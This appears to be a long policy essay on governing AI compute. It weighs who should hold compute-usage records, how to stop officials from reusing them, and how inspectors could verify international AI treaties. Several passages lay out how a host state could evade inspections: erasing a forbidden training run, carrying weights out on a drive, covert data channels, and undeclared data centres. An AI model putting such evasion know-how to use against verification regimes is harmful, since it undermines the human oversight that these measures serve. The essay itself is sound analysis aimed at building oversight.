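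These lists help with export compliance, but they are also commercially valuable. Demand for the chips exceeds supply, so NVIDIA's allocations largely determine which neoclouds grow. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank that backstops its customers. With the lists, NVIDIA could see the order books of neoclouds that compete with the ones it supports, and which customers were moving to a rival's chips. A rule against using the lists for sales would be hard to enforce, because the people who allocate chips also need the lists.

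NVIDIA has a good reason to guard the data, because a leak would cost it sales. But hackers stole about a terabyte of its files in 2022, including employees' passwords and certificates for signing software. NVIDIA is also under US jurisdiction, so a customer in Malaysia who distrusts BIS gains little if NVIDIA holds the records instead.

### The cloud provider

A provider already needs most identity and usage records for billing, so leaving them with the provider creates no new copy to steal. Heim and colleagues think it will often be appropriate for providers to keep such information and give it to the government only when existing law requires it. Under Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme, providers would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

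Providers also have some of the necessary controls. Heim and colleagues note that providers typically audit their employees' access to customer data, recording who looked, when, and whether they had permission. Those audits don't prevent break-ins. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the US Commerce Secretary's email by breaking into Microsoft's cloud, and a government review board blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft. An agency that stores its register in a commercial cloud can be harmed by the provider's mistakes as well as its own.

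The main weakness of leaving the records with compute providers is that some AI developers, such as Google, are their own providers and would be keeping records about themselves. Even an unaffiliated provider may hesitate to report a customer that accounts for a third of its revenue. Providers also can't calculate a customer's total use when the customer rents from their competitors too.

### An independent intermediary

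A separate body could collect records from every provider and pass on only what the regulator is entitled to know. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) suggests a similar role in testing AI models, where a neutral intermediary would see the whole test and tell the developer and the evaluator only what each needs. It warns that developers may resist giving up control, and that someone has to make sure the intermediary is unbiased.

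The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the nonprofit that receives American platforms' reports of child-abuse material, is a useful precedent for a compute intermediary. The platforms keep the evidence for a year, while the centre sorts the reports and forwards them to police forces around the world. In 2024 it received more than 20 million reports. Researchers at Stanford University found that year that police struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because platforms left out important details, and that the centre had trouble keeping engineers who could earn more in industry. A compute intermediary would receive far fewer reports but would compete for the same engineers. If the law gives it enough official duties, courts may also treat it as part of the state, as one court did with the centre.

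Derivatives markets show that a body can hold records for regulators and still be of little use to them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US and the EU required traders to report their derivatives contracts to private companies called trade repositories, which regulators could consult. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on the "London Whale" trades. A commissioner of the US derivatives regulator said the following year that its staff couldn't find those trades in the repositories' data because the reports didn't follow a usable common format. In 2016 the EU's markets regulator fined one repository €64,000 after delays in regulators' access to data had grown from 2 days to 62.

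Foreign regulators also had trouble getting access. A 2010 US law required them to promise to cover certain legal costs before they could see the repositories' data. Many said they had no power to promise this, and Congress dropped the condition in 2015. A compute intermediary would need a fixed report format, regular tests of the regulator's access, and terms that foreign governments can sign.

An intermediary's independence also depends on how it is funded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that auditors of AI companies should be independent third parties whose conflicts of interest are carefully managed. An intermediary that negotiated its fees with the largest providers would fail that standard, and one that relied on an annual government grant would have reason to please officials. A levy on all large providers, at a rate fixed by law for several years, would reduce both pressures.

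### Dividing the power to open records

The simplest way to avoid trusting one custodian completely is to leave records with the provider and let an official ask specific questions about them. The US tried this with phone records in 2015, when Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection and let the agency query phone companies about court-approved targets instead. In 2017, 40 targets still produced 534 million call records, because the answers covered targets' contacts and the contacts' own calls. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of records because phone companies had sent data it had no authority to receive, and it shut the programme down in 2019. A compute law should therefore limit the size of each answer as well as who may ask, and someone should check the answer before it leaves the provider.

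**Secret sharing** prevents any single custodian from opening a record. The provider encrypts the record and divides the key among, say, five holders so that any three can rebuild it. Suppose the key is the number 42. The provider picks a random curve that starts at 42, such as 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*², and gives each holder one point on it:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 50 | 64 | 84 | 110 | 142 |

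Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can work out its starting value, which is the key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 calculate 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. Every possible starting value has a curve that fits two given points, so two holders can't tell which key is right. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

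If each holder had an independent 5 per cent chance of being hacked in a year, hackers would have about a 0.12 per cent chance of getting three of the five shares. But the risks are independent only if the holders use different software and answer to different people, unlike the two agencies that held Clipper's keys. For compute records, the five holders could be the provider, the regulator, a court, an independent auditor and a body chosen by foreign customers. The regulator and the court would then need a third holder's agreement to open a record. Each record should have its own key, so that opening one customer's file does not open the others.

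The same method can add up a customer's use across competing providers. If one provider's figure is 42 units and another's is 30, each provider splits its figure into shares, and each holder adds the two shares it receives. Three holders together can then recover the total of 72 without learning either provider's figure. More elaborate versions reveal only whether the total is above a limit. The holders must still know which customer the shares belong to, so the method hides how much a company rents but not its name.

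**Tamper-evident access logs** show who opened a record. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so deleting or altering an old entry changes every later hash. The custodian regularly sends the latest hash to outsiders, who can use it to detect a rewritten log. An official with direct access to the database could still read records without creating an entry. Key holders can prevent this by releasing their shares of the key only after the request appears in the log. The log should record the official's name, the legal basis and the fields opened. The customer should be told of the search once telling them can no longer harm an investigation.

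Foreign customers may want someone to monitor searches in real time. Under a 2010 agreement, an overseer appointed by the European Commission can block the US Treasury's searches of European bank-transfer data. A similar overseer could hold one of the five shares.

### When there is no time to ask

Officials will object that divided custody is too slow in an emergency. If someone is copying a dangerous model's weights or AI agents are attacking a hospital, investigators can't wait for a committee to meet.

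Most urgent steps don't require the records. The provider can suspend the account at once, and US law lets it volunteer customer data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Five holders may also be easier to reach than one. If each has a 10 per cent chance of not answering on a given night, at least three will answer 99 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a single holder. The holders would have to be on call and have software that lets them approve a request in minutes.

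The objection is stronger if the holders answer but disagree about whether to open a record. A law could let two holders open a record for 24 hours and require a judge to review the decision afterwards. But such exceptions tend to spread. Between 2003 and 2006, the FBI used more than 700 "exigent letters" to get phone records without the usual legal process, and the Justice Department's inspector general found that there was sometimes no emergency. Emergency access should therefore be limited to who used the computing power and how much they used, and the custodian should publish how often officials use it.

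### Matching custodians to information

No single custodian suits all five levels of information. A regulator needs to hold only the short register of very large users, because it has to question those users. An intermediary is most useful for combining records from competitors or checking a company that would otherwise check itself.

Content should stay with the customer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) shows how an inspector might still get evidence about it. A device would intercept every link between a data centre and the outside world and give the inspector only hashes of the traffic. The developer would keep the data, which a trusted cluster could later check against the hashes. The design is meant for sites with 100,000 chips or more. Each side would have to be satisfied that the other couldn't misuse the device.

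| Level | Best custodian | What leaves its hands |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Cloud provider | Names and parents of very large users, to the regulator; other details on a specific legal demand |
| Quantity used | Cloud provider, with an intermediary to add up totals | A range, if the combined total is above the threshold |
| Chip location | Intermediary that runs the checks | Failed checks, to the export-control agency |
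| Type of workload | Cloud provider for rented chips; intermediary for a developer's own data centre | A label that the customer can't explain |
| Content | Customer | Hashes or proofs; files only under a warrant |

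## Keeping the records from being used for other ends

A custodian that keeps hackers out may still have to share its files with other parts of its government. Tax inspectors could use compute records to compare what a company spends on chips with the income it declares, sanctions investigators could search the ownership data for blacklisted names, and police could check which accounts were active during an online fraud. The contact details in BIS's January 2024 draft could help immigration officers find foreign customers who live in the United States. A trade official could tell a domestic company about a foreign competitor's plans. An administration that wanted to punish a critic could find out which provider the critic depends on.

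In the November rule, BIS wrote that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the US export-control system. Customer records that a Malaysian data centre compiles for a licence application could therefore also become evidence against Malaysia in a trade dispute.

There is no documented case of officials reusing compute-monitoring records for any of these purposes, but this isn't very reassuring because hardly any such records exist yet. The 2024 draft apparently never became final, and the November rule is only weeks old. The aims of the identity checks also grew before anyone had collected any records. President Trump ordered the checks in 2021 to keep foreign hackers off American servers, and by 2024 Allison and Triolo thought the information could also help in understanding AI risks in biosecurity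 and disinformation. Older systems for payments, cash and tax offer better evidence of what happens to such records over time.

### How older records acquired new uses

Officials tend to reuse records when the data already exist, a new need arises, and the law sets few conditions on access. All three conditions applied to international bank payments after the attacks of 11 September 2001. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, kept a copy of them on a server in the United States. The US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over messages, without first going to a judge, and searched them for evidence of terrorist financing. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), SWIFT reorganised its storage in January 2010, and the Treasury then needed an agreement with the EU to continue the programme. The European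 Parliament rejected the first version and accepted a revised one that July.

Inflation widened cash reporting more slowly. In 1972, under the Bank Secrecy Act, the Treasury made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that this threshold had never changed, though inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. The higher threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent each year since 2014. Banks, casinos and other businesses filed about 167 million reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of them through the official portal.

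Congress has meanwhile widened the law's purposes, which now include criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, preventing terrorist financing, and assessing risks to banks. At the time of GAO's survey, 327 law enforcement agencies could search the reports directly. A compute register could grow in the same way, because as chip prices fall, more people can afford to exceed a fixed number of operations, much as inflation pushed more transactions over the $10,000 threshold.

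After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax files, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing information with other agencies except under strict conditions. In 2025 the IRS signed an agreement to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) with criminal cases, and ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS sent 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). Tax law generally requires a judge's order before criminal investigators can see what people put in their returns, but ICE asked only for addresses, for which a written request is enough.

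The request has to include the taxpayer's name and an address, which shows that the agency already knows something about the person. Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postcode. According to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*, a judge remarked that "Don't Care 12345" would have been good enough. The law also allows disclosure only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the case, but a single ICE employee received all of the roughly 47,000 replies.

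Courts have blocked this procedure but not the agreement behind it. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the agreement was probably lawful as written. The challengers argued that Congress had never meant the law to allow mass requests for addresses alone, but the judges refused to add a limit that isn't in the text. On 8 September the same court upheld an order against the procedure because the IRS had ignored two of the law's conditions. A separate order from a judge in Massachusetts bars ICE from using the addresses it already has. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that at an October hearing on the government's appeal, judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

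### When another use is legitimate

A complete ban on reusing the records would be hard to defend. A front company that smuggles chips may also move money for someone under sanctions. If a BIS official checks who owns a customer and discovers a blacklisted arms dealer, a complete ban would stop the official from telling anyone, without protecting any legitimate privacy interest.

Reuse has also produced results. Between December 2018 and November 2021, the Treasury received 508 requests from European authorities and provided 47,845 leads from the SWIFT data in response. The European Commission credits the programme with supplying missing links in terrorism investigations, including one into an attack in Vienna. But the agencies that run the programme chose the examples, and the Treasury said it often didn't hear whether its leads had helped.

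American law enforcement agencies also defend the bank reports, and American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* describes them resisting calls from the industry and Congress for fewer. It is hard to tell who is right, because GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies largely don't collect data on how they use the reports or what effect these have on cases. Investigators can't know in advance which cash reports they will need, so the unopened ones aren't necessarily worthless. But the government stores about 18 for each one that investigators open through the portal, and banks pay for much of this. In a 2020 review of 11 banks, GAO found that checking identities and reporting transactions made up more than half of their compliance costs on average.

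A workable compromise would let officials pass on evidence they come across but bar other agencies from searching the register for it. The BIS official could tell prosecutors about the arms dealer, and the prosecutors could ask a judge for access to the rest of the file. Congress could also make sanctions offences involving AI chips part of the register's main purpose, since the same investigators would be looking at the same front companies.

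### Which limits have worked

Stating a purpose in law limits how records are used only if it rules out some uses. The SWIFT agreement permits searches only for terrorism and its financing, and the available evidence suggests that the Treasury has kept to this. The Bank Secrecy Act, by contrast, rules out almost no investigation. BIS's stated aim in November, protecting "national security or foreign policy interests", is just as broad. Even a narrow purpose must be defined, because "terrorism" has come to cover new groups. In its 2019–2020 evaluation, the Treasury recommended requesting data from three more jurisdictions because of racially or ethnically motivated extremists, while dropping three others. European law has a general rule of purpose limitation, but it covers only personal data, so it would not protect most companies' usage records.

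The second limit is to require a warrant for any other use of the records. The tax case shows why this requirement has to cover basic identity data, since ICE asked for the one item that didn't require a judge's approval. The US Constitution probably won't require a warrant for names and chip-hours, so the statute has to. Requiring probable cause would prevent the records from being used for ordinary tax assessments and routine immigration checks.

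Keeping the records apart from other databases makes the remaining limits much easier to enforce. The Treasury holds the SWIFT data in a secure facility with no connection to other databases, and allows no copies except backups. This slows European investigators, because the Treasury won't send them leads in digital form. By contrast, nine federal agencies had agreements in March 2023 to download the cash reports and combine them with their own data. The agencies have to log their searches, but the Treasury bureau that runs the database doesn't track what they do with the copies.

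Fixed deletion dates have mostly worked. The Treasury must delete SWIFT messages within five years of receiving them if no analyst has extracted them, and since January 2018 software has done this automatically. In September 2020 the Treasury discovered some older messages that staff had accidentally saved while moving data to new storage. Analysts couldn't search them, and outside auditors watched the deletion a week later. Messages that an analyst has opened have no fixed deletion date, and the Treasury may keep them for as long as they are needed for an investigation. In the latest review it had identified none to delete, even though analysts close most of them after a few seconds and never use them.

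Query logs worked well for SWIFT because overseers appointed by SWIFT and the European Commission read them. Analysts must enter each search's link to terrorism before running it. In the three years under review, the overseers checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114 for being too broad. By contrast, no outsider checked ICE's requests before the IRS answered them. The IRS admitted only in February 2026, during the lawsuits, that it had acted on incomplete addresses. The courts now require it to give notice before disclosing more, because an unlawful disclosure is very difficult to undo.

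Outside audits vary a lot in strength. The Commission's reviewers examined 20 SWIFT searches themselves and found no violations. If 10 per cent of all searches had broken the rules, there would still have been a 12 per cent chance of drawing 20 clean ones. An auditor needs a random sample of about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation that occurs in 1 per cent of searches. An audit's strength also depends on who can dismiss the auditor. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the SWIFT programme in 2020 and approved of its design. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum.

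Penalties are a weak deterrent when an agency breaks the law as a matter of policy. Wilfully disclosing tax information is a crime, and victims can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, but neither rule stopped the IRS from sharing addresses with ICE in 2025. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the judges' warning that officials face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful violations. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it was defending the policy in court. People whose addresses were shared can't sue if they never find out. The Massachusetts order is probably a better deterrent, because an agency gains nothing from data it can't use.

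Sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, have a mixed record. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 under pressure from an approaching expiry date. But surveillance under Section 702 has continued since that law lapsed in June 2026, because a court had already approved another year of it. The SWIFT agreement renews automatically each year unless one side gives notice, so nobody has to defend it in a vote. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has no expiry date.

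### A model clause

A law that created the register of very large compute users could include the following clause:

1. Officials may use a record only to enforce the duty to report compute, export controls on AI chips, or sanctions breached through trade in AI chips or the rental of them.
2. No other agency may obtain or search a record without a warrant naming the customer. An official who finds evidence of a serious crime while using a record under paragraph 1 may give prosecutors what they need to apply for a warrant.
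3. Each request must name one customer and the official investigating it. No agency may copy the register or connect it to another database.
4. The custodian must delete each record after two years. Any agency that has received a record must delete it by the same date, unless a judge allows more time for a named case.
5. The custodian must log each request, its legal basis and its result, and tell the customer within a year unless a judge postpones the notice.
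6. Each year GAO must check 300 requests chosen at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and publish how many it found unlawful and how many helped an investigation.
7. No agency may use a record obtained in breach of this clause, or anything learned from it, against the customer. The customer may claim $10,000 or its actual loss for each breach, whichever is greater.
8. The reporting duty and all approvals under it end after five years unless Congress renews them. The custodian must then delete the register.

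Officials may use the register to look for undeclared training runs, smuggled chips and related sanctions offences, and anyone who wants to use it for another purpose has to convince a judge. If ICE sent a list of a million names, the custodian would refuse it under the first three paragraphs. A fraud investigator with good evidence against one company could get that company's record. An official who wanted to look up a critic of the president might succeed by inventing a suspicion. But the log would contain the official's name, GAO might pick that request for review, and the company would normally hear about it within a year.

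The clause gives the audit to GAO because GAO answers to Congress, and a president can't dismiss its head. It requires officials to record results because nobody did so properly for bank reports. If GAO finds after five years that officials have opened 5 per cent of the records, Congress can raise the threshold before it renews the duty. Ending all approvals on the day the law expires keeps collection from outliving the law, the way it has under Section 702.

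The clause does not cover the provider's own invoices. Investigators could still subpoena them under existing law, but they would need to know which customer's invoices they wanted and which provider to ask.

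## Inspecting foreign data centres while protecting secrets

A domestic law restrains a government's own officials, but it doesn't prove anything to a rival government. If the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without approval, neither could check the other's compliance by subpoenaing a cloud company. Each would have to let the other's inspectors, or devices that do their work, into buildings that contain some of its most valuable secrets.

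### Why rivals might allow inspections

Some limits are worth accepting only if a rival accepts them too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a country that develops AI cautiously on its own may weaken its industry and still face the dangers of its rival's models. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, say that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. Verification also has a commercial motive, because proof of how buyers use AI chips could replace some of the American export bans that now cover whole countries. Baker, Kulp and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a bad enough scare can make even rivals cooperate quickly.

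The host of an inspection has four main things to lose:

| Secret | How an inspection could expose it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy leaves on a drive or through a hidden signal | Only isolated machines on the site process them |
| Algorithms | Inspectors read code or settings | Software checks the code, and no inspector sees it |
| Military work | Inspectors see what a hall is for | Separate buildings, covered equipment |
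| Citizens' data | Records kept for inspectors contain users' messages | Short storage periods, exemptions for shared clouds |

The location of a data centre is less sensitive. An enemy could use a list of sites to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less by accident.

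### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection". The host has to admit the inspectors but may limit what they see, an arrangement known as managed access. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the procedure:

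1. The host learns which site the inspectors will visit at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country. No inspector may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state.
2. The accuser proposes a perimeter around the site. If the host objects, it must propose another that contains the whole of the first. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's version becomes final.
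3. The host records the vehicles leaving the site until the inspectors get there and watch the exits themselves.
4. The host must let the inspectors inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. They begin with the least intrusive methods.
5. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present.
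6. The host may use "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms to enter.
7. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way. It could partly uncover a machine, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The last duty stops a host from using covers to hide a violation. Random selection keeps most of the site closed to inspectors, but the host can't know in advance which rooms they will see.

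This timetable works better for inspecting chips than software. Up to five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. A host would struggle to remove thousands of servers unnoticed in that time, but could easily stop a forbidden training run and erase the files. The convention also doesn't let inspectors search people or private cars leaving the site, and the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model fit on a drive that an employee could carry out in a pocket. An AI treaty therefore needs evidence recorded before anyone requests an inspection.

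Challenge inspections are also untested in a real dispute. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory", two years after a gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. States have rehearsed these inspections, but rehearsals don't show how a government with something to hide would respond to a real one.

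### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads. A radiation detector can show that a container holds a real warhead, but its readings would also reveal design secrets. Researchers therefore built information barriers, which analyse the readings inside a closed device and show the inspector only yes or no.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can examine. TRIS uses custom hardware that only analyses a compressed version of the radiation readings.

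The host has to trust that an inspection device won't leak secrets, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged it to show compliance. According to Cankaya, three decades of nuclear research have produced mutually trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks. Checking an AI workload can mean rerunning a large model on some of the most complicated chips in existence. Cankaya therefore proposes using several machines that check one another, so that no single machine needs both sides' trust.

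### An inspection step by step

Suppose a treaty allows only approved models, and the host has a data centre with 20,000 H100s in 625 racks. The inspection below combines managed access with Cankaya's design.

Long before the visit, technicians put network taps on the cables between the AI servers and the outside world. The taps give the inspecting state only hashes, like the device for fingerprinting a cluster's traffic, while the host keeps the traffic or what it needs to reproduce it. The host also checks every hash, so a tap can't send other information hidden in its messages.

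1. **Declaration.** The host lists the chips' serial numbers and provides plans of the building. It also labels stretches of the recorded traffic, for example as "reply to a user" or "file download", without disclosing their contents.
2. **Count.** Escorted inspectors count the racks and compare the rooms, power supply and cooling with the plans. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear plants for hidden rooms in a similar way. The host has switched off screens and covered unrelated equipment.
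3. **Choice of racks.** Each side seals a number in an envelope. They open both envelopes together and put the sum into an agreed formula that picks 60 racks, so neither side can steer the draw. As with the earlier spot check of 60 chips, this would very probably reveal a fault that affects one rack in 20. At each rack, the inspectors check serial numbers and look for cables that bypass the taps.
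4. **Neutral machines.** A guarded room on the site contains three small clusters with no outside connection. The host trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. The inspectors choose hashes at random, and the host feeds the matching traffic to all three clusters. Like Shavit's trusted cluster, each one checks the traffic against the hashes and repeats the computation. It also checks whether the model is on the approved list.
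5. **Agreed output.** Nothing leaves the room unless all three clusters give the same answer. If they find no problem, the answer is only a list of the hashes they checked. Otherwise it identifies the hashes of the suspicious data. A relay belonging to the host removes any message hidden in the signal or its timing, and both sides receive identical copies.
6. **Erasure.** Technicians fill the clusters' memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it from unpredictable places within a time limit. A machine that had kept a secret file wouldn't have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would take measurably longer.

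Cankaya proposes this kind of erasure for the host's own servers, where it could remove a hidden job. Erasing a group of servers would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their solid-state drives. Such drives may have spare capacity that the method can't reach, so in the neutral clusters it would be safer to destroy them.

The fourth step relies on software to recognise a violation. Checking a model against a list is easy, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone plan a cyberattack requires judgement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues compare three ways to do this. Fixed tests leak the least information, but their designers have to anticipate every trick. Human auditors can follow up on a clue, but they remember what they see, so they might have to be volunteers who live in isolation. AI auditors, if reliable enough, could investigate and then have their memory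 erased.

### What exists, and what it might cost

Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable today but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors and six included challenge inspections.

Some of the equipment for the other steps also exists. Frankfurt's stock exchange uses network taps to record its traffic. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The engineering company Amodo has run early experiments in memory wiping. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the work, argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that such tools would let the US and China slow down without trusting each other.

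Nobody has built the complete system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives only a schematic design for a tap that neither side has to trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to ready, though nobody knows how well these would work against a determined government.

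Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At $30,000 per chip, the 20,000 H100s cost $600 million, so the limit would be $60 million, or ideally $6 million. Installation should take weeks or months. No trial has shown that anyone can meet these design goals. Replacing chips whose built-in security proved inadequate would cost far more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimate $120 billion for 4 million H100s. By comparison, they found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure processors attached to chips, and an announcement of another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

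States could practise verification before they negotiate a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a testing ground, because checking where chips are requires some of the same methods. For example, an auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre, which they rate as less invasive than a visit.

Who would send the inspectors is also undecided. Hosts may trust a third party more readily than a rival, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that an international body would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence. Petrie and colleagues prefer secure processors partly because they doubt that all the major powers would trust any such body.

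The United Nations wants some form of independent oversight. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Agreeing on methods is much easier than giving foreigners the right to enter a data centre, so even a framework completed on time might not include inspections.

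### Spying under cover of inspection

The fear that inspectors will spy has a historical basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Escorts and rules on inspectors' nationality help, but the equipment inspectors bring is a greater risk than what they see.

Model weights are much easier to protect than short secrets because they take far longer to leak. Cankaya thinks it is far easier for engineers to keep hidden signals from server halls below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 200 years, but sending a page describing a new training method would take only 24 seconds. The neutral clusters therefore need much stricter shielding than the halls, which is feasible because they might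 fill only three racks. A cluster could also leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Faults cause a second problem, because a state that treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the treaty. A reader of the draft's online version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, objected that AI auditors might raise so many false alarms that a cheating host could persuade inspectors to ignore them. Cankaya accepts that the two sides would need to test the system for typical errors first and agree on how to investigate an alarm.

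### Sites that nobody declared

Even a perfect inspection of a declared data centre would not show whether a country also has a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of capacity, a site just below that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months.

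The research group Epoch AI located sites containing only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Less is known about the several million others. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous models come to need less compute, finding hidden sites is the first part of a treaty to fail.

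If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, as Shavit proposed, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Employees could also expose secret projects, since building a leading model has taken many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. But AI now does much of this work, so a secret project may need fewer people. If someone reported a suspicious building, under managed access the host could keep its military equipment covered while inspectors checked from the doorway that the building had no racks of servers.

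### Tenants who never agreed to an inspection

A data centre's owner can let inspectors in but can't waive its customers' rights in their files. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires host countries to give inspectors as much access as their constitutional limits on searches allow. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required officials to obtain a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection whose target refused consent. Officials would have no suspicion to support such a warrant for a random check of a cloud customer's data.

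Under Cankaya's proposal, the data never leaves the site and no inspector sees it. This protects the data from foreigners but creates a new domestic record. The taps capture everything that crosses the boundary, including other tenants' traffic, and the host has to keep it available in readable form. Under *Podchasov*, storing this traffic would interfere with users' rights even if nobody looked at it. Cankaya wants the records to remain available so that better software can find old violations, but a privacy regulator would want them deleted quickly.

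If only the customer held the encryption keys, the host couldn't supply a readable copy and would fail the check. Customers could release their keys to the neutral clusters, but they would then have to trust machines chosen by two governments.

The better solution is to keep most tenants out of the system. A treaty could cover only clusters that developers use for frontier models, and require anyone who rents thousands of linked chips to agree to inspection in their rental contract. Cloud companies would have to keep those clusters physically separate from the servers of hospitals and small businesses. Inspectors could still count the chips in the shared halls and meter their power. These measurements would show whether a large training run was likely, without recording anyone's messages.
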